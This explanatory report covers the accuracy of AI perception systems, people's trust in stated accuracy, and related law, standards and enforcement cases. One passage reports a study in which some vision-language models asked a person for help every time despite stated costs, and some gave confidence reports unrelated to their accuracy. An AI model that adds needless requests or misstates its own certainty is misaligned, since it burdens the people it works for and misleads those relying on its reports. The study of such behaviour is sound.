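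The number of known failures also depends on how closely cars are monitored. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing a stop arm, so the district could count violations that no police officer had seen. A district without such cameras might report none, even if cars there committed just as many. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, it had one incident on file, from a media report, but judged that others were likely because the cars had driven so many miles.

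People can be harmed even when a system makes no error. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation. No sensor on the car could have detected the child through the SUV, but a careful driver might have slowed down because it was school drop-off time. Investigators have to decide what the car should have done as well as what it detected.

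The companies hold much of the missing information. The NTSB built its timeline from recordings that Uber supplied, and Waymo's recall reports contain its own account of each cause. Waymo also found the first known case of the school bus fault, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, without a police citation. If Waymo can search its records for cars that passed a stopped bus, it can probably also count those that waited. With both counts for the weeks before and after 17 November 2025, NHTSA could calculate how much the correction had reduced the failure rate.

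## Experiments on people who are told how accurate a system is

When a perception system leaves the final decision to a person, the result depends on how well that person judges when to follow the system. Telling people how accurate the system is might help. In experiments, people follow a system more often when its stated accuracy is higher, but seeing a short run of its results can weaken or cancel this effect. How people respond also depends on which mistakes the system makes. A system can instead show its uncertainty about each case with a confidence score, a list of possible labels or a request for help, but all three are least dependable on unseen objects.

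### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,994 American online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, a worker gave an answer, saw a model's answer and could then switch to it. Some workers read beforehand that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in a large earlier test, and others received no figure. The model gave every worker the same answers.

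Workers who disagreed with the model switched to its answer more often if they were told its accuracy was 90% or 95% than if they were told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation between workers in how often they switched. After 20 cases, the workers learned how many they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%. In the remaining 20 cases, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation.

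Two further experiments varied the model's score in the first half. In one, 757 workers were told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%. The stated accuracy still affected how often they followed the model after it scored 100%, but had no detectable effect after it scored 55%. In the other, 1,042 workers were told 50% or 90%. A higher first-half score led them to follow the model more often in the second half, whatever its stated accuracy. The stated accuracy also had an effect, even after a score of 55%, perhaps because the two figures were further apart than in the 757-worker experiment.

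Some of these reactions were more reasonable than others, because 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is 90% accurate will score 80% or less on 20 cases about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the stated accuracy. It will score 55% or less only about six times in 100,000. A worker who sees a score that low has good reason to think the stated accuracy does not apply to these cases, as would happen after a distribution shift.

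An airport officer finds out whether the scanner was right only when it raises an alert. About one in a hundred of the example scanner's alerts is right, although its maker can truthfully state an accuracy of 99%. If officers react as the online workers did, they will soon discount the stated accuracy. A stated positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right, would at least match what they see.

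### Which mistakes people accept and notice

In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz asked 50 people how acceptable they would find various imaginary systems. One was a home alarm that recognises residents and reacts to strangers by texting the owner in one version and calling the police in the other. The survey described each system's sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) as counts, such as eight correct detections out of ten, and varied both from 50% to 100%.

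Acceptability rose with a weighted average of the two measures,

PPV^α × sensitivity^(1−α),

where α is the weight that people give to avoiding false alerts. It was 0.42 for the alarm that sends a text and 0.53 for the one that calls the police. Suppose alarm A detects every intruder but half of its alerts are false, while alarm B never raises a false alert but misses half of the intruders. If the alarm sends texts, A scores 0.75 and B 0.67. If it calls the police, A scores 0.69 and B 0.72. The police weight is too uncertain to show that people would really prefer B, but the difference between the two weights is better supported. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one product and not in another, depending on what an alert sets off.

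The survey is a better guide to which errors people mind than to how much accuracy they demand. The 22 people Kay and colleagues asked about weather forecasts rated the forecasts they used as more acceptable than imaginary ones of the same accuracy. The survey also included no system with a positive predictive value below 50%, whereas in the New York subway trial only 12 of the weapon scanners' 130 alerts (9%) found a weapon, even counting knives.

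People's impression of a system's accuracy also depends on how obvious its mistakes are. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people 30 sentences, each labelled as describing a "jacket" or a "laptop". Some sentences were easy to label ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), some were difficult, and some could describe either product equally well. Participants judged whether each label was right, then estimated how many were right overall.

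| Wrong labels | Actual accuracy | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8, all on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| 8, all on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| 8, all on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| None, mixed sentences | 100% | 82% |
| None, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

Participants tended to accept the label when they were unsure. In the third group, they agreed with 67% of the labels on the impossible sentences, although only 20% of those labels were right.

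Perception models often fail on images that people find easy. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, for example, models lost accuracy while trained people lost almost none. Users may underrate a model that makes such mistakes. They may overrate a model that labels blurred scans, because they cannot easily tell when a label is wrong. This is an extrapolation, since Papenmeier and colleagues used text and did not tell participants that a machine had supposedly chosen the labels.

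### False alarms, misses and the 70% rule

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect automated aid. They concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012), using 12 studies. They estimated the break-even point at 65%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the 70% rule is only a rough guide.

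A bigger problem is that the rule uses plain accuracy, which depends on what testers count as a case. Rein and colleagues applied the rule to a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The program's accuracy was above the whole confidence interval when they counted many aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the whole interval when they counted none. The rule is useless when targets are rare, because even a device that never raises an alarm would pass.

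False alarms and misses affect people differently. Psychologists call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, because people begin to ignore the alarm, and misses should reduce reliance, because people begin to check for themselves. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Faults occurred in half of the trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials:

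- The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault.
- The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

People detected faults less accurately with either imperfect aid than with no aid, though the difference for the miss-prone aid could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues measured detection by d′, which is higher the better a person separates faults from normal readings. The d′ was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still reported a fault after 35% of its false alarms. This aid never missed a fault, but students using it steered worse while it was silent than students with the perfect aid did, apparently because the false alarms had also reduced their trust in its silence. Each group had only seven or eight students.

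In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a steering task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Two versions of the alert were each right in 75% of cases, but one missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms, while the other missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. With the second version, pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.

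The difference may lie in how many alarms were false. In the second version tested with pilots, 72% of alerts were correct, compared with 56% for the students' aid that was prone to false alarms. Lowering the alert threshold to avoid misses may therefore help users up to a point and harm them beyond it. When targets are rare, the share of correct alerts is often far below both figures.

A maker can also tell operators in advance what share of alarms to expect to be right. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier studies and found that people obeyed more alarms without checking as this share, the positive predictive value, rose. In an experiment where participants used an imperfect aid while doing a second task, those told how likely the aid was to be right adapted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience. They also received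 feedback after every trial, which an airport officer does not get for bags that raise no alarm.

#### Graded alarms

An alarm can also indicate how likely each threat is. In one version of the pilots' experiment, the alert said "conflict" for a clear threat and "traffic" for a borderline one. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from this graded alert over the two-state alert. In their first experiment, pilots responded faster with the graded alert when steering was easy, but slower when it was hard. Wickens and Colcombe also cite two earlier experiments in which graded alarms helped, in one case when the other task was difficult. The evidence is too mixed to assume that an extra alarm level will help a busy operator.

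### Confidence scores

A confidence score is like a graded alarm with more levels. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 online workers and showed a confidence score with each of the model's answers. Some workers saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. The model's stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%.

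The table shows the effects before workers learned how well the model had done, for the groups whose model was right in 55% of the first 20 cases.

| Change | Effect on belief that the model was right | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence scores | Up 7.2 points | Slight increase in following the model, possibly due to chance |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | Up 2.7 points | Up 5.5 points in switching to the model's answer |

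Confidence scores mainly changed workers' beliefs, while stated accuracy changed their behavior. But each worker saw scores from only one range, so the comparison does not show how well people use differences in scores from case to case, which is the main purpose of a score. Ignoring the scores was also partly reasonable, because they clearly tracked correctness in only one of the four models.

People may underuse even a good aid that reports its certainty. In an experiment by McCarley (2020), people sorted signals from noise with an aid that gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. The aid had a d′ of 3, which at a neutral threshold means detecting about 93% of signals and raising false alarms on about 7% of noise trials. People working with it still did poorly, and they used its judgements much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's.

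Better use of confidence scores would not solve the problem of unseen objects, because calibration does not hold for them and the system can still give them high scores. An officer who had learned to trust scores above 0.95 would be more likely to accept a wrong label for such an object.

### A list of possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list that contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer needs labelled examples from outside the training data, say 99 bags. The developer notes the score the model gave to the right label for each bag, ranks these scores from highest to lowest, and takes the 90th, say 0.15, as the cut-off. The system then lists every label that scores at least 0.15.

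| New bag | Scores | List shown |
|---|---|---|
| First | gun 0.55, hair dryer 0.30, drill 0.10, bottle 0.05 | gun, hair dryer |
| Second | gun 0.95, hair dryer 0.03, drill 0.01, bottle 0.01 | gun |

If a new bag comes from the same distribution as the 99, its correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, which means it is at least 0.15 and the label is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists.

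The 90% is an average over all bags. If one bag in ten held a small pistol, the lists could omit "gun" for every one of them and still contain the right label 90% of the time. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each known class if they have enough examples of each.

If the model has no label for grenades, no list it produces for a grenade can be right. If 5% of bags held objects without a label, the share of lists containing the right label would fall from 90% to 85.5%. If the model gave the grenade a score of 0.97 for "bottle", the list would contain only "bottle" and look as certain as the list for an ordinary bottle. A new make of pistol does have a label, but the score for that label may tend to be lower than those of the 99 examples, so the counting argument fails. New examples can restore the guarantee after a change of scanner, but a developer can't collect examples of objects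 nobody has thought of.

### Asking for help

A system can also ask a person when it is unsure. KnowNo, a method for robots, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, point out that this method guarantees coverage but does not weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake.

Their own method does. A simulated robot arm has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After a useless answer, the robot acts on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

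acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p.

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when the robot's probability of being right, p, is 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because the expected loss is then 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If a question adds only 1 unit of loss, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. If a question adds 10 units, the robot should never ask.

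The six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested, which take images and text as input, did not choose this way. When the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10, three of them still asked every time, and a fourth asked in only 19 to 29% of cases at any cost. The models' stated confidence was not a useful guide either. One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another reported 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs.

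Asking still helped. The four models with enough data chose the right cause in 70 to 81% of the cases where they asked, while from images alone they did no better than always guessing the most common cause. But the "person" they asked was a program that usually named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options. When it described the cause more naturally ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%, while two others stayed about as accurate. Real people, like the remote worker who was wrong about the school bus, may also make mistakes more than 5% of the time.

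A measured p can be badly wrong under new conditions. One of the study's image classifiers identified the cause of placement failures with 99.8% accuracy in the usual test, but with 60.5% accuracy from camera angles absent from its training data. Suppose a robot relied on this classifier and a question cost 1 unit. Based on the 99.8% figure, the robot would act without asking, at an expected cost of about 1. At the new angles, acting would cost 4.95 on average, compared with 3.1 for asking. For an unseen object or cause, p may be zero with nothing to indicate it. Even a correct answer to the robot's question may not help if the robot has no label or repair that fits.

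### From volunteers to operators

The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers, students and people recruited through mailing lists. None of the experiments tested drivers, radiologists or security guards at work. The student pilots came closest to real operators, but they steered a cursor on a computer screen.

Online workers probably show fairly well how people without special training react to a stated accuracy, but they are a poorer guide to how experts react. In the first half of the experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, workers' own first answers were right only 54% of the time, so most had little reason to prefer their own judgement. Yin and colleagues found signs that people trust a model more after learning that it has done better than they have. An experienced radiologist will often have done better than the model on some kinds of case, and might react differently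 to the same stated accuracy.

The stakes and the work also differ. A bonus of up to $4 did not detectably change how workers used the model, but Yin and colleagues warn that life-or-death decisions might. In both alarm experiments, about half of the cases were real targets, whereas a guard may work for months without seeing one. The Swedish mammography trial did involve practising radiologists, but it could not isolate the effect of showing them AI scores.

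An airport could run a more direct experiment with the guns its testers already plant. It could randomly assign officers to be told either the scanner's sensitivity or the share of its alerts that are right, then compare the share of flagged guns each group finds. If one group found 90% and the other 80%, about 200 flagged guns per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The airport would need more guns if each officer handled several, because results from the same officer are not independent.

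## What laws, standards and sellers' documents say about accuracy

Operators can allow for a system's mistakes only if its maker has measured them and passed the figures on. From December 2027, EU law will require makers of some perception systems to do this, but it sets no minimum accuracy and lets them choose the measure. Technical standards explain how to test a system and mostly let the maker decide what result is good enough. In the United States, regulators have acted against three companies for advertising claims that their evidence didn't support.

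### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article does not define "appropriate" or name a metric. A provider might therefore declare plain accuracy, even though a device that never raises an alarm can score 99.99% on it when alarms are rarely needed. The Commission must encourage better measurement methods, with help from metrology bodies and others. *Robustness and Cybersecurity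 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 13 covers the instructions themselves, which must be complete, correct and clear to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must include:

- the accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, with its metrics
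- known and foreseeable circumstances that may change that accuracy
- performance on particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- changes to the system that the provider planned before its first assessment
- maintenance, including software updates.

The second item is the most relevant to objects a scanner has no label for. Any maker can foresee that such objects will turn up, even though it can't list them all, so a strict reading would require a warning about them. Similarly, the maker of the mammography AI tested in Scotland could have foreseen that hospitals would upgrade their X-ray machines.

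The list does not explicitly include the number of trials, a confidence interval, the base rate or how much two units of the same product disagree. A provider could argue that "97% sensitivity" is enough, though a deployer could answer that nobody can know what accuracy to expect without the other figures. Article 13 concerns only deployers, so it gives a passenger whose bag is searched no right to the figures.

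#### Which systems, and when

The duties were to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

| Perception system | Where the Act lists it | Do Articles 13 and 15 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a distance | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
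| Medical AI that needs an outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft, airport security equipment, machinery | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |

The last row covers much of this subject. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the law on civil aviation security in Section B, and the same site's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) puts motor vehicles there too. For these products, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes each sector's rules. Until it does, the maker of an airport scanner has no duty under Article 13 to declare the scanner's accuracy. For medical devices, the Commission may limit the Act's duties where medical law already covers them equally well.

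A component of a regulated product can be high-risk even if its purpose is not safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of gas-saving boiler software, which counts as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak. The draft counts false negatives, false positives and drift as kinds of failure, so a wrong label can be a failure even when nothing has broken.

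A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but in 2028 a police force could buy a face recognition model with no declared accuracy. This exemption also gives makers a reason to delay redesigns, including ones that would improve accuracy.

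The European standard that should explain how to meet the accuracy requirement is at an early stage. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, lists the project's start as 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first deadline. StandICT.eu's entry of the same name describes it as a general standard for all sectors, so it is unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for any particular product. Standards bodies have already published a quality management standard for the Act, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, but the one on risk management is still in development.

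### What the technical standards ask for

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) is the most direct guide to measuring a classifier's performance. It starts with controls on the test: representative data, correct reference labels, a recorded computing environment, and no test examples in the training data. It then defines the usual metrics and warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. The right metric depends on how the classifier will be used, so the maker has to choose one and justify the choice.

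The specification also lists statistical tests for deciding whether two models really differ. One of them, the McNemar test, suits software updates because it compares two models on the same objects. It uses only the objects that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If b objects go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

With 80 harmful flips and 60 corrections, the test statistic is 400/140, or 2.9. That is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the test finds no clear difference in accuracy. But 140 labels have changed, and a maker who reports only the test result hides that from the user.

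TS 4213 has no section on repeated sensing of the same object or on objects outside the known classes. ISO's members are reviewing a draft of its replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, which extends the method to other tasks, such as predicting a number.

Two safety standards cover road vehicles. The older one, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It calls whatever sets off such a hazard a triggering condition. Reflective strips on dark clothes would be a triggering condition for the two cars that failed to brake for them.

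ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers must reduce the risk from the known hazards and search for the unknown ones, through analysis, simulation and driving. They also need a criterion for when the remaining risk is acceptable, which the maker proposes and uses to work out how much testing is required. If the criterion is a death rate no higher than human drivers', then by the rule of three, the maker needs at least hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

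ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on the AI components of a vehicle. The maker must derive safety requirements for each component, specify and check the datasets, argue from evidence that the component is safe enough, and monitor its performance after release. The standard sets no general error rate for a pedestrian detector, so a buyer who knows that a car meets it still needs the test results to know how often the car fails to detect pedestrians.

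### Medical models that change after approval

A declared accuracy goes out of date when the maker retrains the model. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can authorise some changes in advance. Its guidance for AI devices, in the version of August 2025, recommends that such a plan have three parts:

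- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker can release an update without another application only if the update follows the plan and passes the plan's tests. The maker proposes the tests and the pass marks, but the FDA reviews them before any update exists, which makes it harder to change the pass marks to suit a disappointing result.

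A plan whose pass marks limit only the overall fall in sensitivity could allow an update that misses many cancers the old version found, so the pass marks should also limit these negative flips. A plan does not cover changes that other companies make, such as the X-ray machine upgrade in Scotland.

### Why the usual safety engineering does not fit

All these documents draw on a method that engineers developed for brakes, valves and ordinary software. Engineers write down what each part must do, build it, and check it against the written requirement. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, explains why this method breaks down for learned components.

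The first problem is that the training examples act as the specification, but they can't include every combination of inputs. Engineers must assume that the model behaves sensibly between the examples.

It is also hard to check that a learned perception system meets its requirements. Engineers can sometimes prove that ordinary software does, but similar proofs for neural networks cover only narrow cases, such as very small changes to an image's pixels, and do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which is limited by the number of samples they can test.

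Safety engineers also rely on keeping a system within its operating conditions. A car approved only for dry motorways in daylight needs a way to detect rain. If it uses a camera and a learned model for this, the check has its own errors and may fail in the same bad weather as the system it protects.

Finally, new objects will appear even within the operating conditions. The National Academies recommend a separate novelty detector for each learned component, but these detectors are hard to test. Once engineers have collected examples of a new object, they will usually want to train the model on them, and then the object is no longer new to the model. They can hold some examples back for a test, but the result applies to future objects only if the held-back ones resemble them, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

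The National Academies propose dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, with a separate accuracy target for each. High accuracy in common scenarios could then no longer offset failures in rare ones. A team independent of the developers should collect the test data. In use, the system should slow down or take another look when it is unsure, and engineers should keep collecting examples of new objects and retraining the model.

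This programme is sensible, but it does not remove the problem it starts from. The report concludes that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that engineers must redesign them to hold a verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions. It also acknowledges that learned perception will never be perfect and that systems in open surroundings will keep encountering new kinds of object. A maker can verify accuracy in the scenarios on its list, but in other scenarios the car's safety depends on whether it detects that something is unfamiliar and how cautiously it then behaves.

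### When claims outran the tests

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* defines a system's intended purpose under the AI Act to include what the provider promises in its advertising. A maker who advertises a scanner as detecting all weapons may therefore be held responsible for its performance on all of them. American regulators have reached a similar result using older laws against deceptive advertising.

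In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the scanner maker Evolv. Evolv had advertised that its AI scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings, and had sold them to many schools. According to the complaint, the scanners missed some weapons and flagged items such as laptops and water bottles. In one case, a student carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate, according to the complaint. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and required it to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

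A week later the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, a seller of face recognition software. The company had claimed its software was among the most accurate on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and that many of the images were altered copies. In NIST's public tests, the company's software was not among the top 100, and its error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also settled without admitting the allegations. It may no longer make claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing to support them.

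Neither settlement sets a minimum accuracy. Evolv may sell a scanner that misses knives if it describes the scanner honestly. The FTC did not need to establish the true error rates, because a company must have evidence for a performance claim before advertising it. Bringing such a case is therefore quicker than fully testing the product, but a buyer who reads the settlement does not learn how many guns the scanner finds.

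California's motor vehicle department argued that Tesla's product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" suggested that the cars could drive themselves. Its main evidence was that drivers had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla replied that it told its customers this clearly. In December 2025, after a hearing before an administrative judge, the department found that the marketing had broken state law. It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars but gave the company time to change its wording. In February 2026 the department dropped the suspension, announcing that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

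### A specimen statement for a scanner

An honest statement of accuracy can be short, as in the example below for an airport scanner used to find guns. The scanner and all its test results are invented. The left column is what the officer reads, and the right column gives the evidence the maker would need.

| Statement for the officer | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| In tests, this scanner flagged 1,940 of 2,000 guns (97%). For guns and bags like those tested, the true figure is probably between 96 and 98%. | 2,000 different guns, each scanned once in a different bag |
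| It also flags about 1 in 100 harmless bags. | 10,000 harmless bags chosen at random from the airport's traffic, of which it flagged 100 |
| Only about 1 alert in 100 is a real gun. In a lane with 2,000 bags a day, expect about 20 false alerts a day. | Calculated from the first two results, assuming that one bag in 10,000 holds a gun |
| Two scanners of this type can disagree. They gave different results for 12 of 400 bags with guns (3%). | The same 400 bags, scanned by two units |
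| These figures are for software version 4.2 at the standard alarm setting. | The version and setting used in every test |
| Not tested: guns in pieces, 3D-printed guns, grenades and other explosives, and bags packed with dense metal. Other objects may also be missed. | The list of everything the testers scanned |
| If the scanner raises an alert, hold the bag and search it, however many false alerts you have had today. If you cancel an alert, tell everyone who received it. No alert does not mean no gun. | The 60 missed guns, and past incidents in which people acted on a cancelled alert |

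Passengers need only one sentence: "In tests this scanner found 97 of every 100 guns, but about 99 of every 100 bags it flags contain no gun, so an officer checks each one." Someone whose bag is searched can see from this that the alarm was probably false. The sentence leaves out the software version, which passengers can't use, and the untested objects, which would mainly interest smugglers.

The statement leaves out plain accuracy, which would be about 99%, because it does not match what officers see when they open flagged bags.

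To check that the evidence supports each line, the maker can use a method Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for safety arguments. The maker links every claim to its evidence with an explicit argument, then looks for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the claim. Some defeaters, such as a second test with a result of 90%, contradict the claim directly. Others, such as the discovery that the testers used only large revolvers, only weaken the support for it.

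The most likely problem with the detection rate is that the testers scanned the same guns repeatedly. If they had scanned 200 guns ten times each, and the correlation between scans of the same gun were 0.5, the 2,000 scans would be equivalent to about 364 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 95 to 99%. The statement should give the number of different guns as well as the number of scans.

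The share of real alerts depends mostly on the assumed base rate, which is the least certain number in the statement. About one alert in 11 would be real if one bag in 1,000 held a gun, but only about one in 1,000 would be real if one bag in 100,000 did. An airport can correct the stated share from its own records after a few months, because officers open every flagged bag and see which alerts were real.

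The 3% disagreement comes from only two units, so it is weak evidence about the hundreds that the maker may have sold. It is still useful to an airport that plans to rely on a second scan. Suppose each unit missed 12 of the 400 guns, and six of those were the same guns. Sending every bag through both units would then cut the misses from 3% to 1.5%. If the two units failed independently, the figure would be about 0.1%.

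Nobody can finish the list of untested conditions, so it ends with a general warning, and the maker should keep the full list of tested objects for any airport that asks. The line on software is the easiest to support and also the easiest to forget. When version 4.3 arrives, the maker should withdraw the statement until it has run the test guns through the scanner again.
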